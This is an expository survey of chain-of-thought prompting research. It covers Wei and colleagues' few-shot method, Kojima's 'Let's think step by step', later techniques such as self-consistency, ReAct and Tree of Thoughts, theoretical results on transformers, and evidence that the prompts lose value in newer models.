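An ordinary few-shot prompt contains example questions with their answers, followed by a new question. Wei and colleagues added a chain of thought between each example question and its answer. The model continues the pattern, so it writes its own chain of thought before answering the new question.

One example in the paper concerns a server room that starts with nine computers and gains five more every day from Monday to Thursday. The chain of thought multiplies the four days by 5 to get 20 new computers, then adds them to the original 9. It ends with the answer, 29, in a fixed phrase that a program can find and grade. LaMDA, the Google model used in most of the early experiments, produced the phrase only about 80% of the time on GSM8K. The researchers marked replies without the phrase wrong, so LaMDA's scores may be slightly too low.

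The researchers wrote eight chain-of-thought examples by hand, without adjusting them to get better results, and used the same eight for nearly all the maths tests. None of the examples takes more than two operations. No more than eight would fit, because the input was limited to 1,024 tokens. The prompt contains no instruction to reason or explain the answer.

### Models, tests and main results

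The final version of the paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2022, covers five families of models. LaMDA, which Google built for conversation, came in five sizes from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. PaLM, Google's largest model, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The researchers also tested four sizes of GPT-3, up to 175 billion parameters, in versions that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The other two models they tested were UL2, with 20 billion parameters, and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code.

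Every model picked the most likely token at each step, so repeating a run would not produce a different answer. For LaMDA, the researchers also averaged the results over five random orders of the examples. Order can matter a great deal. On one test of whether a film review is positive, GPT-3's accuracy had ranged from 54% to 93% depending only on the order of the examples. LaMDA's GSM8K scores varied by about half a point.

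The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two largest models with published sizes, with ordinary prompts and with chain-of-thought prompts.

| Test | PaLM 540B, ordinary | PaLM 540B, chain of thought | GPT-3 175B, ordinary | GPT-3 175B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school problems | 17.9 | 56.9 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| SVAMP, problems with varied structure | 69.4 | 79.0 | 65.7 | 68.9 |
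| ASDiv, diverse short problems | 72.1 | 73.9 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| AQuA, multiple-choice algebra | 25.2 | 35.8 | 24.8 | 35.8 |
| MAWPS, four older collections | 79.2 | 93.3 | 72.7 | 87.1 |
| CSQA, everyday knowledge | 78.1 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 73.5 |
| StrategyQA, yes-or-no puzzles | 68.6 | 77.8 | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| Working out dates | 49.0 | 65.3 | 43.8 | 52.1 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 80.5 | 95.4 | 69.6 | 82.4 |
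| Plans for a household robot | 80.8 | 91.7 | 81.7 | 87.5 |

Chain-of-thought prompting helped most on problems that take several steps. PaLM scored 94.1% on the one-step problems in MAWPS with or without it, but its score on the multi-step problems rose from 42.2% to 94.7%.

PaLM's 56.9% on GSM8K slightly beat the roughly 55% scored by OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier. The lead was about 25 problems out of 1,319, close to a tie, and PaLM had three times as many parameters. It is more impressive that PaLM was given only eight examples and one attempt at each problem.

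AQuA is a 2017 collection of algebra problems with written rationales. PaLM and GPT-3 both scored 35.8% on it, slightly below the 36.4% that a small purpose-built network had reached five years earlier. With chain-of-thought prompting, LaMDA's score on AQuA fell from 25.5% to 20.6%, about what guessing would give. GPT-3's scores also fell on two of the commonsense tests. Wei and colleagues acknowledge those two declines but write that the method helped everywhere else, overlooking LaMDA's decline on AQuA.

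The commonsense prompts had the same three-part form. In one, the question is whether it is plausible that João Moutinho caught a screen pass in the NFC championship. The chain of thought is that Moutinho is a soccer player and the NFC championship is part of American football, so the answer is no. PaLM scored 95.4% on these sports questions, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. These results are weaker evidence of sound reasoning than the maths results, because a model can easily reach a correct "yes" or "no" through a bad argument.

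Two toy tasks tested whether a model could apply a procedure to longer inputs than those in its examples. In the first, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". All the examples had two words. PaLM got 7.6% of two-word names right with ordinary prompts and about 99% with chains of thought. With chains of thought, it also got 63% of four-word names right. In the second task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after some people had flipped it and others hadn't. Chains of thought raised LaMDA's accuracy from 49%, no better than chance, to 99.6%.

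### How large the model has to be

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models of around 100 billion parameters or more, and called it an emergent ability, one that small models lack and large models have. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. The GSM8K results by model size, again in percent, show this pattern.

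| Model | Parameters | Ordinary prompt | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 422 million | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
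| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

These results don't support a threshold as high as 100 billion parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion parameters and improved LaMDA's somewhat at 68 billion. On GSM8K, it goes from hurting to helping somewhere between 8 and 62 billion. On easier tasks, it helps at smaller sizes. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 4.2% to 15.8% on the multi-step problems in MAWPS, and UL2 rose from 34.2% to 51.4% on CSQA.

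Size alone is also a poor guide to a model's score. The mid-sized PaLM scored twice as high as the largest LaMDA with less than half the parameters, and Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data might explain PaLM's advantage. In the first version of the paper, the original GPT-3 did about as well as LaMDA on GSM8K, so roughly 15%. The further-trained GPT-3 in the table, presumably the same size, reached 46.9%.

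Training can reduce the necessary size much further, as Recchia's long-division model and *TinyGSM* show. The *TinyGSM* model had 1.3 billion parameters and, with a verifier, beat every score in the table. The 100-billion figure is best read as a rough description of how the general-purpose models of early 2022 responded to a prompt, rather than as a minimum size for working in steps.

Still, the finding explains why the technique could seem not to work. Anyone who tried it on a model they could run at home, such as GPT-2, was using one small enough that writing out steps made its answers worse. The same was true of AI Dungeon players who had been given the game's weaker model without being told.

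### What the control experiments rule out

The largest LaMDA model scored 6.5% on GSM8K with ordinary prompts and 14.3% with chains of thought. A chain of thought adds an equation, extra tokens and relevant words, and the gain might come from any of these alone, so Wei and colleagues tested each possibility on that model.

Google's researchers first had the model write only an equation before its answer. It scored 5.4% on GSM8K, so the equation alone did not produce the gain. They attributed this to the problems being too hard to turn into an equation in one step. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. The model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and gave the answer as 6. With a chain of thought, it worked out 5 points for the second period and reached the correct total of 9.

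By coincidence, the wrong equation also equals 9 when worked out correctly, which points to a second problem, that the model was bad at evaluating equations. In the first version of the paper, Wei and colleagues reported that it got 83% of equations with one operation right, 36% of those with two, and 9.5% of those with three. When a calculator evaluated the equations, the equation-only score on GSM8K rose from 5.7% to 15.2% and the chain-of-thought score rose from 14.8% to 19.5%, cutting the gap from about nine points to about four. Perhaps half of the benefit over bare equations on GSM8K therefore came from splitting up the arithmetic, and the rest from splitting up the problem. On four easier collections, equations with a calculator did slightly better than chains of thought with one.

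The second control, the row of dots, scored 6.4%, so extra passes through the network were not enough on their own. The comparison was slightly uneven because the number of dots matched the number of characters in the equation, and a full chain of thought is longer. The result rules out a gain from filler text in a model not trained to use it, but leaves open whether training could make filler useful.

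For the third control, the researchers moved the chain of thought to after the answer. The prompt contained the same explanations, which might have helped the model draw on relevant knowledge, but the model had to answer before writing any steps. It scored 6.1%, so explanations in the prompt do little by themselves. The result is compatible with Latitude's theory that writing down a relevant fact makes a model more likely to use it, because the fact would have to come before the answer.

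Finally, the researchers tested whether the gain depended on one person's way of writing. Two other co-authors independently wrote steps for the same eight questions, which scored 15.5% and 17.6%, both higher than the original. A deliberately terse version scored 11.1%. All of these are well above standard prompting's 6.5%, although all three writers were researchers on the project who knew what the steps were for. Increasing the number of ordinary examples from 8 to 16 did not let standard prompting catch up.

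Outside arithmetic, the wording mattered more. On the coin task, the three writers' prompts scored 99.6%, 77.5% and 71.4%, where chance is 50%. The paper's first version also included a task that involved reversing a list of objects. Two of the co-authors, like the players who had found the right prompts hard to write, could not write a prompt that solved it despite their best efforts, while a third wrote one that solved it perfectly. One of the eight examples in the printed prompt for that task ends with the answer 29, apparently left over from the arithmetic example about a server room.

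The researchers also read a sample of LaMDA's chains of thought on GSM8K. In the paper's first version, 49 of 50 correct answers followed from sound reasoning. The exception was a problem about 36 penguins, a third of which go swimming and a third of which go into a cave. The model worked out that each group had 12, then stopped and gave 12 as the number left, which happens to be right. Of 50 wrong answers, 23 needed only a small fix, such as a corrected calculation or one added step. The other 27 had serious errors, usually a misunderstanding of the question. When the researchers later compared two sizes of PaLM, the larger model avoided many of the smaller one's missing steps and misunderstandings.

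### The January version and the later ones

The January 2022 version of the paper used LaMDA, with a smaller check on the original GPT-3. It did not include the PaLM results that most people have in mind when they cite the paper. Its best GSM8K score was 14.8%, or 19.5% with a calculator. Wei and colleagues compared this with the 18% OpenAI had achieved by fine-tuning GPT-3 on 500 problems. OpenAI's best system had already scored about 55%.

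The January version also directly compares prompting with fine-tuning. LaMDA solved 31.0% of the problems with a calculator after training on all 7,473 GSM8K training problems, against 19.5% with eight examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning did worse than prompting, at 14.0%, when the training was limited to 2,261 problems of at most two operations, like the eight examples. These results suggested that prompting needed very few examples and got more out of simple ones, but that a laboratory with thousands of solutions, as OpenAI had, would do better to train on them.

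This changed with PaLM, which Google described in a paper that April. The second version of the chain-of-thought paper added results for PaLM, which scored 57% on GSM8K with a chain-of-thought prompt, compared with 33% for a fine-tuned GPT-3 without a verifier. The third version added the full GPT-3 results, more tests and more control experiments. The fifth added Codex, whose GSM8K score of 63.1%, or 65.4% with a calculator, was the highest in the paper. Two more Google researchers became authors during these revisions.

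The name and the basic finding therefore date from January 2022. The evidence that might persuade a laboratory to spend heavily came some months later, and resulted as much from a new model as from the prompt.

### Whom the paper credits

Wei and colleagues named OpenAI's verifier paper and Google's scratchpad paper as the works closest to their own. They also cited the 2017 algebra rationales, and in a later version they called Recchia's work on long division the most closely related on numerical reasoning. They credited OpenAI's GPT-3 paper for few-shot prompting.

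Google's paper cites Reynolds and McDonell only for the point that results depend heavily on a prompt's wording. It doesn't mention that their 2021 paper had proposed asking GPT-3 to solve a problem "by splitting it into steps". Google's paper also doesn't mention the AI Dungeon players, Robertson's post or Latitude's recipe. Researchers seldom search message boards and company blogs for prior work, so omitting these sources is weak evidence about what the team knew.

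The January version described itself as "the first to use a prompting-based approach" to show reasoning in off-the-shelf models of sufficient size. Taken literally, this claim is hard to defend, given what GPT-3's users and the scratchpad team had already done with prompts alone. It is much easier to accept as a claim about a systematic demonstration in ordinary English across many kinds of problem. The corresponding passage in the final version omits the word "first".

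### What publication added

The paper gave the technique its lasting name, "chain of thought". Until then, people had called it an internal monologue, a scratchpad, a rationale or just a "reason", so someone who knew one of these terms could not easily find work that used the others. Wei and colleagues considered calling the steps a "solution", which they often are, but preferred a term that suggested thinking on the way to an answer.

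Readers of Branwen's page in 2021 could learn that GPT-3 sometimes did better when it explained its answers, but not how much better, on which problems, or whether the gain came from sampling more than once. Google's paper answered all three questions and printed its prompts in full, so any GPT-3 customer could check the results by pasting in the eight examples. Its controls ruled out some explanations for the gain, and its results by model size showed later researchers that the method was not worth trying on small models, at least without training them.

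Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, treats the episode as a case study in AI risk. The GPT-3 paper had come out 19 months earlier, so the field took a year and a half to learn that a publicly released model was far more capable than it had thought. Matuschak takes this as a sign that developers may be unable to evaluate a model reliably before releasing it. That conclusion holds up, since OpenAI's own tests had missed the effect. But players had found it within weeks, and most of the 19 months passed before anyone measured the ability and told researchers about it. The original GPT-3 also showed only the modest improvement reported in the January version, while the jump to 46.9% came from a later model.

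Google's standing brought the idea a wider audience than any message board could. Pichai (2022), the company's chief executive, presented it in the opening keynote at Google's annual developer conference in May, within four months of the preprint. The Chinese text of the speech, published by Google (2022), describes chain of thought as a new technique and calls its combination with PaLM promising. Google's *Understanding the world through language*, a page for the general public, compares the method to algebra homework, where a pupil has to show how they got the answer.

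Much of this work could have been done outside Google. GSM8K was already public and OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 in four sizes, so anyone with an account could have compared the two kinds of prompt and found that only the largest model benefited. But outsiders could not run PaLM, which Google kept private, and PaLM was the first model to match OpenAI's trained system using a prompt.

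## "Let's think step by step", May 2022

Google's method required people to write worked examples. Four months after Google's paper, Kojima, Gu and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google found that one sentence could bring much of the same improvement without examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), they began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

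### Two calls for each question

The method runs the model twice. In an example from Kojima and colleagues, the question is how many punches Joe threw in a fight of five three-minute rounds if he averaged 25 a minute. The first prompt contains the question and the opening sentence of the answer, "Let's think step by step." The model then works out that Joe threw 75 punches per round and 375 in the whole fight. The second prompt repeats the first prompt and the model's steps, then adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model fills in 375, and a program records the first number in this output.

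Google's prompt needed only one call because its examples all ended in a fixed phrase, which the model copied. Without examples, the model could end its steps in any way, so the researchers had to prompt it separately for the answer.

The ordinary zero-shot prompt put "The answer (arabic numerals) is" straight after the question, so the model had to answer without writing out any steps. The exact wording sometimes mattered a great deal. On the yes-or-no puzzles of StrategyQA, accuracy appeared to rise from 12.7% to 54.8% with the step-by-step prompt, but the ordinary prompt scored 54.3% when it ended in just "The answer is", so the steps had added almost nothing. The main results don't have this problem, because the ordinary prompt with the shorter phrase still scored only 22.7% on MultiArith and 12.5% on GSM8K.

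### Results on other tasks and models

Kojima and colleagues used the same sentence on twelve sets of questions. Most of their tests used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Adding the sentence raised accuracy from 22.4% to 33.5% on the AQuA algebra problems, from 49.3% to 67.5% on questions about working out dates, and from 0.2% to 57.6% on joining the last letters of four names. It made little difference on two sets of easy arithmetic problems, most of which take one step.

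On everyday-knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On one question about what would be necessary for getting in shape, the model listed exercise, a healthy diet and sleep, and then chose three of the five options.

Eight chain-of-thought examples still did better than the sentence, scoring 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. But the examples have to suit the task. With examples drawn from everyday-knowledge questions, the model scored only 27.0% on MultiArith.

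The model also tended to continue after it had solved the problem. In one question, 15 people, 8 of them children, go to a restaurant where adults pay $5 and children eat free. The model correctly calculated that the 7 adults would pay $35, but then added the 8 children to the $35 and answered $43.

### Sixteen opening sentences

The researchers compared sixteen openings on MultiArith. Some encouraged reasoning, some discouraged or misdirected it, and some had nothing to do with the problem. The table shows some of them.

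| Opening of the answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
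| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |
| Ordinary zero-shot prompt | 17.7 |

The irrelevant openings, like the row of dots in Google's paper, show that giving the model extra room to write is not enough to improve its answers. After "It's a beautiful day", the model had the same two calls and the same space as after "Let's think step by step", but it did worse than when it answered immediately. The opening about reaching an incorrect answer is harder to interpret, because a model that followed it perfectly would score zero.

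"First," did almost as well as "Let's think step by step," although it contains no instruction and only makes a list of steps the natural continuation. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) recounts that Wang and Zhou showed in 2024 that a model may write out steps with no special prompt if the software makes it start from a different first token.

Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better opening phrases automatically. By November, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) had a method, which they described in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. One language model proposed many instructions, and a program scored each by how well a model performed with it. The search also found better prompts for zero-shot chain of thought.

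### Why it took almost two years

GPT-3's users had almost two years to try "Let's think step by step" before the paper appeared, and a proper test would have been cheap. According to *The GPT-3 Family*, OpenAI charged $50 per million tokens in September 2020. Running all 600 MultiArith problems through both calls takes roughly 300,000 tokens at most, which would have cost about $15.

Reynolds and McDonell had already published the idea in a prompt about splitting the problem into steps. Kojima and colleagues tested that prompt 15 months after its publication, and it scored within seven points of their own prompt, "Let's think step by step".

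One explanation for the delay is that nobody had measured the effect. Another is that earlier models responded less well, so there was less to notice. Kojima and colleagues tested the largest original GPT-3 and two later instruction-trained versions on MultiArith, so the earlier and later models can be compared. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Ordinary zero-shot | "Let's think step by step" | Eight ordinary examples | Eight chain-of-thought examples |
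|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 14.0 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 33.7 | 93.0 |

Adding "Let's think step by step" made the original GPT-3 almost six times as accurate, raising its score from about 20 problems to 114. Anyone who had run this test in 2020 would have seen the effect. But the model still got four out of five problems wrong, so a person who tried the sentence on five problems had about a 35% chance of seeing no correct answers. With text-davinci-002, that chance was less than one in a thousand.

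Both explanations therefore apply. The original GPT-3 already showed the effect, but seeing it took a systematic test, and the people who had the idea didn't run one. OpenAI released text-davinci-002 in March 2022, and a few casual attempts on that model would have been enough to see the effect. The paper appeared about two months later.

As with Google's examples, the sentence did not help small models. It barely changed the scores of the three smaller sizes of GPT-3. Five models that anyone could download, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, scored below 4% with or without it.

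### What OpenAI's training may have contributed

If OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to write out solutions, "Let's think step by step" was partly triggering trained behavior, and GPT-3's users in 2020 had less of this ability to discover. Kojima and colleagues argued that such training was unlikely, because they saw nothing specially designed for multi-step reasoning in the training data described in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, its family of instruction-following models.

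That paper describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model scores each answer by how much people would probably like it, but OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 this way. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on LessWrong, corrected the widespread belief that it had. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on answers written by people and on model outputs that human raters gave the top score, 7 out of 7. Jan Leike of OpenAI said in reply to a question that those outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models.

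The model also had a different starting point from the original GPT-3. A copy of OpenAI's model index on the bookmarking site scuttle.klotz.me lists it as based on code-davinci-002, part of a series trained on a mix of text and code. Code spells out procedures one operation at a time, so training on it may have helped. But newer data, a new base model and fine-tuning were all introduced together, so the scores can't be used to separate their effects.

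It isn't publicly known whether the top-rated answers included worked solutions to maths problems. Raters might well have preferred answers with explanations, in which case the fine-tuning would have taught the model to write steps even if nobody had planned it. The model's size is also uncertain. Kojima and the others gave it as 175 billion parameters in a workshop version of the paper, but noted in the final version that OpenAI had published no official figure.

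Instruction training cannot fully explain the effect, because the sentence also worked on models that had not been instruction-trained, including the original GPT-3 and PaLM. PaLM's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

Instruction training seems to have made models more responsive to "Let's think step by step". Compared with the original GPT-3, text-davinci-001 did worse when given chain-of-thought examples but more than twice as well when given the sentence. Most likely, the training made a plain request nearly as good as examples at bringing out an ability the original model already had.

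Kojima and colleagues built on Google's January paper. They took their examples and several of their tasks from it, and they thanked two of its authors for discussions and help with PaLM. They noted that the Google team had not reported any zero-shot results. Even researchers who had spent months on written steps had assumed that a model needed examples. Without the January paper, someone would probably still have tried such a sentence on text-davinci-002, but they would have had less reason to test it on a dozen sets of problems.

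### The instruction in newer models

The sentence began to lose its effect within a year. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) found that ChatGPT's overall accuracy fell from 74% with the one-word prompt "Calculate:" to 66% with a step-by-step instruction. ChatGPT was already writing out steps for long sums and answering easy ones directly. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) notes that developers were by then training their models to write out steps by default.

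In a 2025 Wharton School report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues measured how much the instruction still helped. They tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model was given every question 25 times under each of three conditions: an instruction to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, an instruction to "Think step by step", and no added instruction.

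Five of the models were non-reasoning models. Compared with the direct prompt, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 13.5 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and by 11.7 for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. Replies took 35% to 600% longer. Most models wrote some steps even without instructions, so users got much of the benefit without asking for it.

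Meincke and colleagues also counted how many questions a model got right all 25 times. On this measure, the instruction raised Sonnet 3.5's score by 10.1 points but lowered Gemini Pro 1.5's by 17.2. Longer answers vary more, and this measure is very sensitive to rare mistakes. A model that is right 99% of the time on a question has a 78% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row, and at 97% the chance drops to 47%.

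The other three were reasoning models, which already worked step by step. The instruction improved average accuracy by 2.9 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1 for its o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also made replies 20% to 80% slower.

A similar pattern appears on GSM8K. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this time comparing the original sentence with no instruction. With the sentence, Qwen2.5 rose from 88.6% to 90.9%, and Mathstral, a model specialised in maths, from 83.8% to 86.1%. Llama 3.1 gained more, from 67.3% to 81.4%. In one example, Llama stated a wrong answer and then tried to justify it, which the sentence helps to prevent. Worked examples had become a hindrance to Mathstral, which scored at most 74.2% when the prompt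 contained examples from GSM8K.

Written steps can still matter despite such results. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that many models write steps even when asked for the answer alone, the kind of request the Wharton study used for comparison. To prevent this, they began the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words, much as Kojima and colleagues' ordinary prompt had left no room for steps. They tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on competition maths problems with its reasoning mode off. Its accuracy with "Let's think step by step" was 2.7 points higher than when it was only asked to keep its answers short, and 16.0 points higher than when it had no room for steps.

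The instruction still appears in some official advice. For maths problems, the developers of two families of Chinese reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, recommend adding the line "Please reason step by step". *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) followed their guidelines.

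## Academic follow-up and its influence on frontier labs

By mid-2022, anyone with access to a large model could get it to write out its reasoning steps by including eight examples or a single sentence in the prompt. Researchers then looked for better ways to use those steps, a proof that they matter, and tasks where they don't help. Google employees wrote most of the papers on better prompting, and university researchers wrote most of those on theory and limits.

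### Voting on the answer

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (March 2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues had a model answer each question 40 times and took the most common answer. They used the same eight examples as Google's January paper. The only other change was to choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one, so that the reasoning varied between attempts.

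Suppose a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Five attempts at working out her daily income might go like this.

| Attempt | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, and 9 × 2 = 18 | $18 |
| 2 | Forgets the baking: 16 − 3 = 13 eggs, and 13 × 2 = 26 | $26 |
| 3 | 3 + 4 = 7 eggs used, 16 − 7 = 9 left, and 9 × 2 = 18 | $18 |
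| 4 | Forgets breakfast: 16 − 4 = 12 eggs, and 12 × 2 = 24 | $24 |
| 5 | 16 − 4 − 3 = 9 eggs, and 9 × 2 = 18 | $18 |

Three of the five attempts give $18, one gives $26, and one gives $24. The method returns $18 because it picks the most common answer, regardless of the steps that led to it.

Voting works because wrong attempts tend to give different answers. If a model reaches the right answer 40% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 6% of the time, a single attempt will be wrong 60% of the time. In 40 attempts, though, the right answer gets about 16 votes and each wrong one gets two or three. Voting backfires when one mistake is especially common. If half of all attempts make the same mistake, the vote will usually return it.

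On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM's score from 56.5% to 74.4%, well above the roughly 55% that OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-3 had reached with a verifier. Voting needs no training, unlike a verifier, but it multiplies the compute for each answer by about 40. A good verifier can also pick out a correct solution that appears only once in a hundred attempts, which a vote can't do.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the attempts to which the model assigned higher probability. After they adjusted for length, this scored 74.1%, no better than a simple count of the answers. The model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions.

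### Splitting problems, looking things up and searching

Chain-of-thought prompting does worse on problems longer than the examples in the prompt. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli et al., May 2022) addressed this by first prompting the model to split a problem into easier ones, then prompting it to solve those in order, with the earlier answers included in the prompt.

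"Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested its method on joining the last letters of a list of words. The model first works out that "think, machine" gives "ke", then adds "g" to answer "think, machine, learning". With lists of four words, this method scored 94.0% and chain-of-thought prompting 84.2%. With twelve words, the scores were 74.0% and 31.8%. Zachary Robertson had used the same recursion in AI Dungeon to add up a list of numbers, but now a program carried the results from one prompt to the next.

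Least-to-most prompting had its most striking result on SCAN, a test that involves translating commands such as "look thrice after jump" into actions, in this case JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. It scored 99.7%, compared with 16.2% for chain-of-thought prompting. But the researchers had chosen examples that covered all of SCAN's small command language, which nobody can do for word problems or everyday questions.

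A chain of thought can also go wrong because the model invents a fact. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let the model consult Wikipedia between steps. The model writes a thought, such as which article it needs, and then an action, such as a search. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

ReAct scored 60.9% at checking factual claims, against 56.3% for a chain of thought alone. It did slightly worse on questions that require combining facts from several articles, scoring 27.4% against 29.4%. The researchers read 50 wrong answers from each method on those questions. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with a chain of thought and none with ReAct, which had other failures, such as repeating the same search. Combining ReAct with voting gave the best scores on both tests.

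Yao and colleagues also tried ReAct on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, where with only one or two examples it beat systems trained on thousands of games. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this success to examples that closely resembled the test problems, and reports that even replacing words with synonyms could disrupt the method. This weakens the case that the written thoughts were responsible for the ALFWorld results, but it doesn't affect the Wikipedia results. AI agents now alternate between written thoughts and actions in much the same way, although the ReAct prompts themselves have not lasted.

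Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, addressed early mistakes, which an ordinary chain of thought seldom corrects. Their main test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. For example, one solution for 4, 9, 10 and 13 is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 proposed several first operations and then, given a second prompt, rated each resulting position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". A program kept the five best positions and repeated the process until all the numbers were used.

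Tree of Thoughts solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games of 24. A single chain of thought solved 4%, and a vote among 100 chains solved 9%. About 60% of the chains made the game unwinnable with their first operation. These figures somewhat overstate the tree's advantage. Counting a game as solved if any of 100 chains solved it gave a score of 49%, and this score is achievable without a tree because a simple program can check whether an equation makes 24. In 2023 the exploring and backtracking still depended on an outside program, whereas reasoning models later did both within a single chain of thought.

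### What written steps let a transformer compute

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network with a fixed number of layers. Theorists compare them with circuits of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰.

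Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied this to school mathematics, including arithmetic expressions with brackets, using whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime. They proved that a transformer with any fixed number of layers can't always give the answer directly once expressions are long enough, even if its width grows polynomially with their length. But a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can evaluate expressions of any length if it writes out one operation at a time. They proved similar results for systems of linear equations.

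The impossibility half depends on the widely believed but unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits can get slowly deeper as the input gets longer.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that, for an input of n tokens, how much a transformer gains from chain of thought depends on how many steps it may write. The positive results assume a slightly modified transformer.

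| Steps allowed | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and nothing beyond what a computer can do with a tiny, logarithmic amount of memory |
| Proportional to n | Also any task that means tracking a fixed number of possible states through the input |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

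Following a ball under one of five cups as somebody shuffles them is an example of state tracking. Five distinct cups have 120 possible arrangements, and each shuffle turns one into another. If the conjecture is true, no transformer of fixed depth can give the final arrangement for every long sequence of shuffles without writing intermediate steps. If the transformer writes down the arrangement after each shuffle, it only has to update the previous one.

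Li and colleagues then studied transformers that store each number with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do. They proved that these transformers can solve only a subset of the problems in TC⁰ without written steps, but with T steps can solve anything that a circuit of T gates can. In experiments, shallow networks learned to combine shuffles when they wrote out the steps. Without the steps, networks needed far more layers or failed.

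These theorems don't fully explain the early results. They concern long inputs, whereas the cafeteria problem takes two operations, far fewer than the number of layers in any model that got it wrong. Google's coin-flip task only requires knowing whether the number of flips is odd or even, so it isn't inherently serial either. Li and colleagues found that a single layer could learn to do that directly, yet LaMDA did no better than chance without written steps. The theorems establish what some setting of the parameters could compute, but training may never find that setting. They give a stronger reason to use written steps for long problems, since no amount of training could get a network of fixed depth to solve all of them directly.

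### Where written steps help

Most early tests of chain-of-thought prompting used maths problems, and many people assumed it would help with reasoning of any kind. To check this, Zayne Sprague and colleagues reviewed 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They found 110 papers that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct ones, containing 1,218 comparisons in total.

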